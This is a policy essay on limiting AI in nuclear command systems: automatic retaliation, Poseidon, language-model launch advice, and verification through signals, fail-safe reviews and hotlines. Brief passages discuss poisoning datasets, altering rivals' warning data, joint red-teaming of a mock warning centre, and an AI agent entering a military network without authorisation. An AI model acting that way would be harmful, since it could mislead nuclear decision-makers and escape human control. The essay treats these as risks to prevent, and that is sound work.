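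Taken literally, the threshold could exclude almost anything, because the same brief also says that a failure must not "increase the risk" of catastrophe, and even a faulty radio increases that risk. The 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop recommended comparing each proposed use of AI with alternatives such as simpler equipment or a change of doctrine. The threshold works better with that comparison, which shows whether AI would make the risk higher than it already is.

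The threshold also misses the danger from systems that work as intended, because it covers only failures. A navy's submarine tracker, for example, alarms a rival most when it works perfectly. Each entry therefore needs a grade from the owner for how dangerous the system would be if it failed, and another from the rival for how dangerous it would be if it worked.

In a paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, who runs the Federation's global risk programme, suggested that experts start with the uses of AI that nearly every informed observer considers unacceptable, or whose risks may be unknowable, instead of grading every component of NC3. He observed that people who disagree about nuclear weapons in principle argue more constructively about specific applications. A sceptic of automation, for example, may not mind software that predicts when a part will break.

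This approach produces a short list faster, but it is less helpful with cases in the middle. Workshop participants treated early warning as low-stakes when rule-based software combines the data, but worried more about generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the same month as the workshop report, lists AI in early warning among the uses with significantly higher stakes. For such cases, negotiators could use Saltini's categories and specify the technology, its job and the backup.

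The list of systems to avoid would be easier to sign if a second list set out uses that both sides accept. There was consensus at the workshop that AI in maintenance and force management carries little risk, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) counts predictive maintenance among the technology's benefits. Listing such uses would also partly meet the Western complaint that the UN resolution on nuclear AI neglected benefits. These uses still need some care, since the Federation's memo warns that a poorly secured model of ageing warheads could leak weapons data.

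### Automatic retaliation

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War, is the best-known system of this kind. Leaders would activate it during a nuclear crisis, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. If a command centre outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would check for evidence of an attack. Honrada (2026) writes in Asia Times that this evidence would come from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. In most accounts a bunker crew then has to send the launch order, but in some the system sends it automatically. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

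Perimeter would comply with a ban on automatic launch if a crew had to act before it could launch. Negotiators should be careful not to demand more. A leader who is confident that Russia can retaliate even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Requiring a crew preserves most of this benefit, whereas dismantling Perimeter could make Russia quicker to launch.

Russia would lose the option of removing the crew, which could matter if it feared that they would die or refuse to launch. Britain deals with the same problem without automation, through sealed letters in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. States without submarines that can hide at sea have fewer alternatives, and North Korea's law on an automatic strike suggests that it would be the most reluctant to agree. Automated retaliation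 also has American supporters, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who published "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever" in War on the Rocks in 2024.

Automatic retaliation is the easiest candidate to define, because the definition does not depend on what counts as AI. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 (mentioned by Su and colleagues) would have prohibited using government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. The hard case is a crew ordered to press a button whenever three lights come on. The agreed text can cover this case by requiring the launch order to come from a person with the authority to withhold it.

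### Nuclear weapons that travel without a crew

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that it is about 20 metres long and may reach 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. It also cites Russian experts who expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, was undergoing sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. Honrada mentions an estimate that Russia plans to put 30 Poseidons on four submarines.

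Poseidon differs from a ballistic missile, which also steers itself, in how long it can spend at sea with no people aboard. The Greek outlet Gazzetta (2026) gives its range as more than 9,600 kilometres. Covering that distance would take three or four days even at top speed, and the governments might agree to a ceasefire in the meantime. It is not publicly known whether Russia could recall the vehicle. Dmitry Boltenkov, a military expert quoted by Ifeng, says that Poseidon could also wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it received a signal. If Perimeter sent that signal, as an American naval writer cited by Honrada thinks possible, both the launch order and the delivery of the warhead could be automatic.

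Russia would lose the most from a ban. Gazzetta reports that William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, told the Telegraph that much of Poseidon's value comes from the uncertainty it creates, as well as its possible role in retaliation. Russia has also built a submarine for Poseidon, and presents the weapon as a way around American missile defences. It would probably want limits on those defences in return for a ban, and the United States is unlikely to offer them to get rid of a weapon that adds little to the damage Russia can already do.

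A rule against "uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles" would be too broad, since the term describes every nuclear missile. A narrower rule could bar any vehicle from patrolling or waiting with a nuclear warhead unless people are aboard. Russia could then keep Poseidon as a torpedo that a crewed submarine fires on human orders, but could not leave it waiting in the ocean.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 already prohibits nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside coastal waters, and China, Russia, Britain and the United States are all parties. But its negotiators did not want to stop submarines from resting on the bottom, so Russia could argue that the treaty does not cover a vehicle that can move off under its own power, such as its Poseidon torpedo. The parties could close this loophole by jointly stating that only vessels with a crew are exempt. The statement would not cover a Poseidon floating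 above the seabed, but it might be easier to negotiate than a new treaty.

### Language models in launch advice

No nuclear-armed state has publicly said that it uses a language model to help advise its leaders on a launch. A promise not to use one this way would not require any state to dismantle anything, and states could make it now, before their staffs come to depend on the technology. The United States and China, which have the strongest models, would give up the most potential advantage, but those models have given erratic advice in simulated crises, which suggests that the loss would be small for now.

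It is much harder to say where launch advice begins. A model might summarise intelligence reports without ever recommending an action. Wolfsthal points out that a green box labelled "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one labelled "missile launch preparation detected", even if both are based on the same image. A model that chose the heading could therefore influence the decision as much as one that proposed a strike. Language models may also enter NC3 by default. The Federation's workshop paper notes that AI could become part of NC3 as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, for instance if a routine update added a writing assistant to an office program.

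A rule based on when language models are used may be clearer than one based on what they produce. Workshop participants were less concerned about outputs that people could validate without time pressure, and Saltini thinks a model's tendency to invent things could even help in war games by producing unexpected scenarios. Two states could therefore allow language models in training and peacetime planning, but keep them out of any document or conference that informs a leader between a missile alert and the end of the emergency. Plans a model helped write in peacetime could still reach the leader as options, so officers would have to review them before approval.

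### AI warning tied to launch on warning

In this case, the danger comes from the combination of the AI, the posture and the direct connection between them, so a state could give up any one of the three.

Giving up launch on warning would do the most good but is the least likely step. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. The United States and Russia would lose an option they have kept for decades, partly to protect missiles in fixed silos. Su and colleagues find that states seem more committed to such postures than before, but think the shared risk of basing an early launch on AI could create an opening for talks. China would face an extra difficulty, because promising to abandon launch on warning would imply that it had adopted the posture.

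The connection between the launch command and other systems is a better target for agreement. The Future of Life Institute's framework calls for an air gap, a physical separation between networks, to isolate the launch command from early warning and decision support. A person would then have to carry any information from a sensor to a launch system. Kimball proposes technical talks on a related idea, automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Each state could promise an air gap whatever its nuclear posture, so none would have to disclose that posture. An air gap would add some seconds and might require expensive rewiring, and states that want to automate the transmission of orders would lose part of the speed they hoped to gain.

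An air gap would not stop a wrong warning from persuading a leader. The parties could therefore add a rule against launching on warning unless two sensors agree and no single model has interpreted both readings. The Future of Life Institute suggests backup algorithms trained on different data, which would help but could still make the same mistake. Officers with access to the raw readings would be a stronger check. Pakistan might not have time to follow even the two-sensor rule.

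### Finding submarines and attacking command systems

Many states are working on submarine detection. According to Su and colleagues, China is reportedly planning an "Underwater Great Wall" of uncrewed vehicles that would wait at narrow passages, reveal an adversary's position and even ram targets. The Pentagon's research agency has developed an uncrewed ship to follow submarines continuously. These programmes also protect ordinary warships and trade, so every large navy would lose something by stopping them. Wolfsthal finds it "hard to imagine the President asking the Navy to stop" improving its ability to find Russian and Chinese nuclear submarines.

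He also says the larger fear behind the issue is a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons with conventional missiles and use its defences to stop the rest. Russia and later China have worried about this for decades. Mobile missiles and submarines have made such a strike very difficult. If AI could find them and rapidly coordinate an attack, the strike would look more feasible, even if it remained too risky to attempt. A promise about tracking would address only part of this fear, since the United States would still have its conventional missiles and defences.

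A ban on tracking would also be hard to define by equipment, because the same equipment finds both missile submarines and attack submarines. Negotiators could more easily define it by what a tracking vehicle does, such as following a submarine for days or approaching within a certain distance.

Some parts of the problem of attacks on NC3 look much more negotiable. The Future of Life Institute wants the P5 to promise not to manipulate data about the readiness of nuclear forces, distribute poisoned datasets or carry out cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis communication channels. The proposal's general clause has a drafting flaw, because it prohibits AI "in NC3 systems" that is intended to harm another party's nuclear capabilities, but an attacker would probably run the software from a cyber command or an intelligence agency. The clause also depends on intent, so a state could claim that it had entered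 a network only to spy.

Negotiators could specify which parts of NC3 an agreement covers and which actions against them it prohibits. They could start with crisis hotlines, since neither side gains much from cutting a line it would need to end a war. The two sides could next promise not to alter data in each other's warning systems, because a false picture could provoke the launch that the attacker feared. A promise to leave all of NC3 alone would come much later, if at all, since the United States also uses much of its system for conventional war. Allies complicate even the limited promises. Su and colleagues think that Japan may develop its own means of disrupting an adversary's command systems if it loses confidence in American protection.

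### A ban, a moratorium or rules of conduct

| Form | What it restricts | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Having or using a system, with no end date | Systems that neither side much wants | Needs a precise definition |
| Moratorium | Using a system for a set period | New technology of uncertain value | Each side can prepare for the day it ends |
| Rules of conduct | Particular actions | Systems that both sides will keep | Leaves the capability in place |

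Saltini's 2023 report calls for a P5 moratorium on putting the riskiest models, including large language models, into the most sensitive areas of NC3. It would last until the models became "entirely interpretable" and the technological risks were solved. Nobody has defined complete interpretability, so the moratorium might never end, and a government that objected to a permanent ban would object to it too. Another difficulty, according to Saltini's later brief, is that making large models interpretable currently reduces their performance somewhat.

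A restriction with a fixed term, perhaps three years, would be easier to accept. Before renewing it, the parties could look at the kinds of test that the Federation's memo recommends for American systems, which measure how often a model produces false content under realistic conditions, how tired or distracted operators use it, and how both respond to a deliberate attack. The states could agree on the test methods and on the level of performance that would justify lifting the restriction, and would not need to exchange secret results.

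Moratoriums on nuclear testing have had very different outcomes. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after preparations that its rivals had not detected in time, and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. A moratorium that the United States began in 1992 lasted for decades, partly because American scientists developed other ways to maintain the warheads. A moratorium on language models is likewise more likely to last if officers have a good alternative.

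Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on capabilities that promise an advantage, and propose rules about behaviour instead. One model is the 1989 Soviet–American agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. It prohibits peacetime interference with command and control networks if the interference could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. The United States and Russia therefore already have a relevant rule, although it does not clearly cover secret changes to data. Another model is the voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Its members could extend it to uncrewed vehicles and rule out ramming or prolonged pursuit of submarines.

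Rules of conduct offer limited reassurance, because a navy that stops following missile submarines in peacetime can resume on the first day of a war, when knowing their location matters most. Such rules could still prevent a collision or an alarming pursuit from causing a crisis.

### What rivals could accept first

Nuclear-armed states should first agree to avoid automatic retaliation. China and the United States have already affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia could join them while keeping its Perimeter retaliation system, provided that people still crewed it. The states could next agree to protect crisis channels, since all sides would lose if those channels failed. An air gap between warning and launch systems might follow, once military engineers had confirmed it was practical. China and the United States could also adopt a moratorium on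 using language models to advise on launches, which would not require them to settle the future of the technology.

The other candidates will take longer. Limits on Poseidon probably depend on a wider bargain between Moscow and Washington, and restrictions on submarine tracking would have to begin with conduct at sea. The order may differ for other pairs of states. India and Pakistan, for example, might find it more urgent to protect each other's command centres than to restrict language models.

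This order hardly matches how much states fear each system. China worries far more about losing its launchers than about an American machine that starts a war by itself, but the machine is easier to rule out because it also endangers its owner. A good submarine tracker doesn't endanger its owner, and the rival fears it for the same reason the owner's navy values it. Proof that it worked would make the rival want a ban more and the owner less willing to accept one.

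States have sometimes traded away the weapons their rivals feared most. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders especially feared the American Pershing II missile, which they thought could reach their command centres within minutes. The United States gave it up in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because the Soviet Union agreed to give up far more. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, and inspectors could count them.

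A similar bargain over AI would require each side to offer something of comparable value. China might offer to limit its submarine hunting or the growth of its arsenal in exchange for American restraint in tracking mobile launchers. But software is much harder to count than missiles, and neither government has publicly offered such a trade. The easier entries are still worth agreeing on, provided that both governments keep their unresolved fears on the agenda.

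## Making the promise believable and keeping it working

After two governments agree on which systems to avoid, each still has to decide whether to believe the other. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't by itself show sincerity, because a state that is secretly building an automatic launcher may make the same promise to get its rivals to relax.

### How much a signal should change a rival's mind

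Political scientists who study this problem look for costly signals, which are actions that a sincere state is willing to take and an insincere one would rather avoid. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

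Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a missile alarm is real, also gives the value of a signal. Let *p* be the rival's prior belief, as a probability, that the other side is sincere. Suppose that a sincere state always sends the signal and that an insincere one sends it with probability *q*. After the signal, the rival's belief should be

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If the initial belief that a state is sincere, *p*, is 0.5 and the state gives up nothing by making the promise, every insincere state makes it too. The share of insincere states making the promise, *q*, is then 1, and the belief stays at 0.5. If every sincere state would take a certain step but only one insincere state in five would, *q* is 0.2. Seeing a state take that step then raises the belief to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

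| Share of insincere states that would send the signal | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.5 | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All (a free promise) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One in two | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| One in five | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| One in 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Some sincere states will refuse a costly step because they cannot afford it or fear exposing a weakness. If half of the sincere states and one in ten of the insincere ones take the step, taking it still raises the belief that a state is sincere from 0.5 to 0.83, because only the ratio of those two rates matters. A refusal lowers the belief to 0.36, so it is evidence of bad faith but far from proof.

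A second step that one insincere state in five would take could raise the belief that a state is sincere from 0.83 to 0.96. As with two warning sensors, this works only if the second step can expose states that faked the first. A government that has staged one misleading briefing can easily stage another, so a briefing followed by a different kind of step is stronger evidence than two briefings.

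*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) distinguishes four kinds of cost that can make a state's signal more credible. A state bears tied-hands costs only if it breaks its word, sunk costs immediately whatever happens, installment costs over time, and reducible costs immediately but with the possibility of recovering them later. In Quek's experiments, all four made a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these categories to AI and gave investment in more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost. For nuclear forces, a state could tie its hands with a public promise, sink money into separating its warning and launch networks, or take on an installment cost by keeping trained crews at posts that software could fill.

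### What happens when people play the game

Kydd later modelled reassurance as a game with two rounds. Benign players do best when both sides cooperate, while hostile players do best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Kydd found that, however little the players trust each other, some first-round stakes are low enough for benign players to risk cooperating but high enough to tempt hostile ones to cheat.

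Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a partner, and a hostile player earned the reverse. A player who cooperated when their partner did not earned nothing. First-round payments ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, which is close to the 0.83 in the example.

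But benign players often refused to take the risk when the stakes were high, so pairs of them cooperated most at intermediate stakes. They also did much worse than the model predicts. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at intermediate stakes. Unlike governments, these players knew the rules and the exact odds.

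A costly signal may also fail to persuade the people who most need reassurance. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, in *Price of Peace* (2020), ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who changed their minds most were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals widened disagreement. In the formula, a suspicious official starts with a low *p* and also assumes a high *q*, because a clever enemy would surely send the signal anyway. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.8, the belief rises only to 0.24. A government planning a signal should therefore ask the other side's sceptics in advance what an insincere state would refuse to do. A threat perception exchange is a good place to ask.

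### Why a threat is easier to believe

Voters may punish a leader who threatens war and then backs down, because that looks weak, but breaking a promise of restraint to a rival may make a leader look tough. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for making an empty threat, or did not punish the broken assurance at all. Allies could impose a penalty instead, but only if they object to the breach and can credibly threaten to leave the alliance.

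Many reassuring steps also disadvantage the honest states that take them. A state that opens its command system to a rival's engineers may show them how to disable it. Threats have less of this problem, since a leader who intends to fight loses nothing by promising to.

A state's promise not to build a system is better evidence of its intentions if it could already build the system. When the commander of Russia's missile forces called replacing humans "currently impractical", he revealed little about what Russia would do once it became practical. Yoder makes a similar point about rising states, which have good reason to cooperate while they are weak, whatever they plan to do later.

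In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, an extreme version of this problem. The burdens a state accepts now to show restraint may look trivial beside the gains such power would bring. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it. Changing intentions are a problem for nuclear assurances even if AI never brings that much power. A signal from one president is mainly evidence about that president, so some of the burdens have to fall on institutions that will outlast the administration.

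### What free words can still do

If each state prefers restraint as long as its rival also shows it, the two mainly need to know that they mean the same thing by restraint. A one-sentence joint statement can establish this without further concessions from either side. Officers and engineers in both countries can also learn from it which projects to stop proposing. Without it, two well-meaning governments could set different limits and each think the other had broken them.

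A public promise is also politically harder to break. Before November 2024, an American or Chinese official could have argued for automatic launch as a purely technical matter. Now that argument would contradict a president's published words, and other governments would quote them. The penalty at home may be small, but even a small penalty gives leaders a slight reason to keep the promise.

The need for secrecy can also deter false promises. Yoder and Spaniel, in *Costly Concealment* (2022), argue that a state which appears friendly while preparing something hostile has to monitor its staff and restrict what they tell one another, which makes its policies worse. It would be hard to hide the status of Perimeter's modern successor from the crews it replaced, and engineers who cannot consult colleagues will test a system less well. If these difficulties deter one insincere state in four from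 making a false promise, *q* falls to 0.75 and the promise raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.57. The effect is larger where secrets are harder to keep, so the same promise is stronger evidence from Washington or London than from Pyongyang.

### A reason to break the promise

A state might automate its retaliation to frighten an opponent, as well as to insure itself against the loss of its leaders. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine could gain the same advantage, because the prospect of suicide would not deter the machine from carrying out the threat.

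*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested whether such a threat works. People in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon in Europe. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one version, and members of Parliament saw both in random order.

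| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No statistically clear difference | Higher |
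| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first survey specified that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of the later surveys because a real system might have an override. The politicians' answers are the most relevant. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

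Automating the threat seems to give only a modest advantage. Making the threat explicit mattered at least as much, and it also made the public more willing to spend heavily on defence. The surveys covered one country and cannot show how a cabinet would behave with missiles on alert, but they suggest that a leader in a losing crisis could see some benefit in breaking the promise.

In the surveys' scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real leader who wanted to frighten NATO this way would have to provide convincing evidence, which would also prove the breach. A state that automated its retaliation only as insurance could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Rivals are therefore much more likely to miss this kind of breach.

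### What outsiders can check

Inspectors cannot count software as they counted missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. A warning program may look the same whether or not it can trigger a launch, and an update the day after an inspection could make the findings out of date. A rival that saw the code would also learn how to fool the system. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a file, could in principle prove that a program is unchanged without revealing its contents, but the rival would still have to trust that the hashed file was the one in use.

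The people and equipment around the software change more slowly than the software itself. Launch crews need training, housing and relief shifts. A cable either connects the warning and launch networks or it doesn't, and a large exercise produces movements and radio traffic that intelligence agencies can follow. Promises about people and wiring are therefore easier to check than promises about algorithms, though rivals are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their command posts soon.

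In late 1999, Russia and the United States feared that the date change to 2000 would disrupt warning computers, so Russian officers spent several weeks at a temporary centre on an air base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data alongside Americans. The centre let each side ask about a suspicious reading without inspecting the other's software. The two presidents agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

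For now, rivals will mostly have to rely on substitutes for verification.

### National reports

In a national report, a government describes in its own words how it keeps people in control. UN resolution 80/23 asks nuclear weapon states for this kind of information, and the Russian and American reports to the 2026 NPT conference each include one sentence on this. A report shows official policy and any change in wording since the previous report, but it doesn't show what the state does in practice, and a deceitful state can write one as easily as an honest state.

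Reports would be more useful if they answered specific questions, such as who must approve a launch order, which uses of AI the government has ruled out, when it last reviewed them, and whether the reviewers worked outside the nuclear forces. A false answer would be harder to explain away later than a false claim of "strict oversight", and none of the answers would help an enemy much.

The main risk is that openness remains one-sided. The European Leadership Network (2025) urges France and Britain to lead by example on nuclear safeguards but is not certain that Russia or China would reciprocate. The two countries could limit that risk by starting with facts they would be content to publish even if nobody responded.

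### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States carried out one in 1990–92 and another in 2022–24. Congress ordered the second in a December 2021 law that required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, has since promoted such reviews in talks with experts and officials from other nuclear-armed states.

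The government had declassified parts of the first review, but the Biden administration published none of the findings of the second, which covered AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) says officials withheld them because they worried that other countries would then be expected to publish too, and might decide not to hold reviews at all. The summary accepts this reasoning but also calls the continued secrecy a missed opportunity.

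American experience suggests two rules for a good review. The reviewers should have no current duties in the nuclear force, so that they bring a fresh perspective. People who admit to a weakness should know that nobody will punish them and that what they disclose will stay secret. A review that follows these rules can find problems that a commander would prefer to hide, so it may make the state safer even if no rival learns anything from it.

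A secret review may not reassure other states. Chinese and American participants at a meeting in Beijing in October 2025 agreed that reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification and that states have no duty to share the results, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). These terms make a review easy to accept, but they also make it easy for a state to announce one it never carried out. Pakistani participants in an earlier dialogue objected that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe steps credible (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025).

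A state can publish some details of a review without exposing its weak points. It could give the mandate, the chair's name, the dates, whether the reviewers examined AI, and whether the leader accepted their recommendations. It could later report how many recommendations the armed forces had carried out, which matters because acting on the first American review took several years, under two presidents.

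Other states already have their own procedures. British officials told the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) that they opposed an American-style independent review because Britain reviews its safeguards continuously and the United States independently reviews them every year. Britain therefore lets another nuclear-armed state examine its safeguards, though the two are close allies and British submarines carry American-made missiles. French participants presented their system of government control as a possible model for others, according to a separate summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025). Participants in the Indian dialogue stressed threats from AI, cyberattack and quantum computing, and wanted to distinguish a fail-safe review from routine security checks (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025).

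In February 2026 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, a joint statement with four partner organisations, urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, possibly through such reviews. It names AI in warning, threat assessment and decision-making as a danger. Its signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief, so the idea has some support in the two countries where warning times are shortest. The statement also asks the P5 to endorse fail-safe measures jointly. They could do that in one sentence, but it would be considerably more useful if they also gave a date for each state's next review.

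### Domestic law

An attempt to repeal a law such as section 1638 would give rivals some warning. Congress could also require the defense secretary to certify publicly every year that no software can release a nuclear launch order. If that stopped being true, the secretary would have to lie, resign or report the breach.

Laws reassure rivals less where a country's leaders control the legislature and the courts. A Chinese or Russian statute would still give officials a written instruction, but it would do little to constrain the leaders. Any government can also secretly reinterpret a vague law, so a statute, like the assurance itself, should specify the prohibited action.

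### Shared tests and joint red-teaming

The test methods that states could share to decide when to end a moratorium on language models would also suit systems that both sides keep. Participants in a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research centre recommended sharing evaluations and data sets, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). Shoker, Reddie and colleagues also note that research into making models safer is partly separate from research into making them more capable, so states can cooperate on safety while protecting their capability research. The US and Chinese governments already plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to the EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

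For nuclear warning, engineers could agree on how to measure the chance that two sensors share a false alarm, or how often tired officers accept a wrong assessment. Each government would run the tests privately, so its rival would learn which failures it takes seriously but not whether its systems pass. Developers might tune their software to the agreed tests and neglect other failures. A method for improving accuracy could also improve a weapon. If Chinese warning software becomes better at recognising sunlight on clouds, Americans are safer too, but they would not feel safer if Chinese software became better at finding submarines.

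In joint red-teaming, rival states would work together to attack or trick a system and find out how it fails. No state will let a rival do this to its real command system, but Chinese and American engineers could build a mock warning centre with openly available models and invented data. One team would feed it false readings while retired officers from both countries decided what to report to an imaginary leader. Each side would see which errors fool people and how the other's officers interpret a doubtful warning.

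The teams would also learn methods of attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Organisers should therefore make the mock system unlike any in service and start with accidental failures, such as a broken sensor. Both sides can study such failures with less fear of teaching the other how to attack.

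### Hotlines and incident agreements

Even a sincere state will have accidents, and a rival that cannot get a quick explanation may mistake one for a breach or an attack. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 gave the two leaders a way to reach each other. In 1971 the two governments promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, which is close to a fail-safe commitment. They also promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A drafter could extend that rule to AI by adding "or a serious malfunction of the software that interprets warning data".

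The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea sets out what crews may do near each other's ships. For example, they may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing vessel. The two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents and meet regularly to review them. Sailors can therefore discuss a dangerous manoeuvre as a professional matter long before leaders raise it at a summit. Officers who run warning centres could hold a similar meeting once a year to discuss false alarms, leaving out the technical details.

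The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities contains a procedure that suits software even better. If one side's forces detect harmful interference with their command and control networks and think the other side's forces are causing it, they can notify them without first proving intent. If the other side finds that it is responsible, it must quickly stop the interference. This procedure would suit a case where an AI agent entered a military network without being told to, because its owner might not know what it was doing until someone complained.

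A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has often made contact conditional on the other side's good behaviour. An agreement could counter this by requiring duty officers to acknowledge every message within minutes, even if a political reply takes days.

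### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing have published few rules for the channel they announced in September 2026. The White House said it was for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. In mid-November, EconoTimes still described the channel as under development.

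Officials had earlier discussed a proposal for each side to warn the other if an autonomous system did something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters. Such a warning matters for nuclear forces, but the government giving it would have to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would also have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

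The two governments therefore need to decide who receives the message. On the American side, the treasury secretary proposed the channel, while the armed forces watch for missiles. A report about faulty warning software could be delayed for critical minutes in an office that mainly handles cyberattacks on companies. The two governments should list nuclear command as a separate category and send those reports directly to military duty officers, with a copy to the AI channel. They should also practise sending them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and a monthly test message would be an easy way to start one.

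### The missile that India fired by accident

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a missile, by most accounts a BrahMos, into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in less than four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day. India publicly acknowledged it only on March 11 and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

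The two countries already had a hotline between senior military officers, and Pakistan complained that India had not used it to give immediate warning. They also had agreements to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but neither agreement clearly covered the accidental launch of an unarmed cruise missile. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the notification system had little to do with that. It was peacetime, there was only one missile, and it did not explode.

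A rule to "notify promptly" would probably have failed too. Officers who have just accidentally fired a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour do not yet know why, and their superiors will want to find out before they admit anything. A better rule would let a duty officer send a standard message within two minutes, without political approval, giving the time, place and direction of the launch and whether the missile was armed. The cause could follow later, since India's first public explanation was incomplete anyway.

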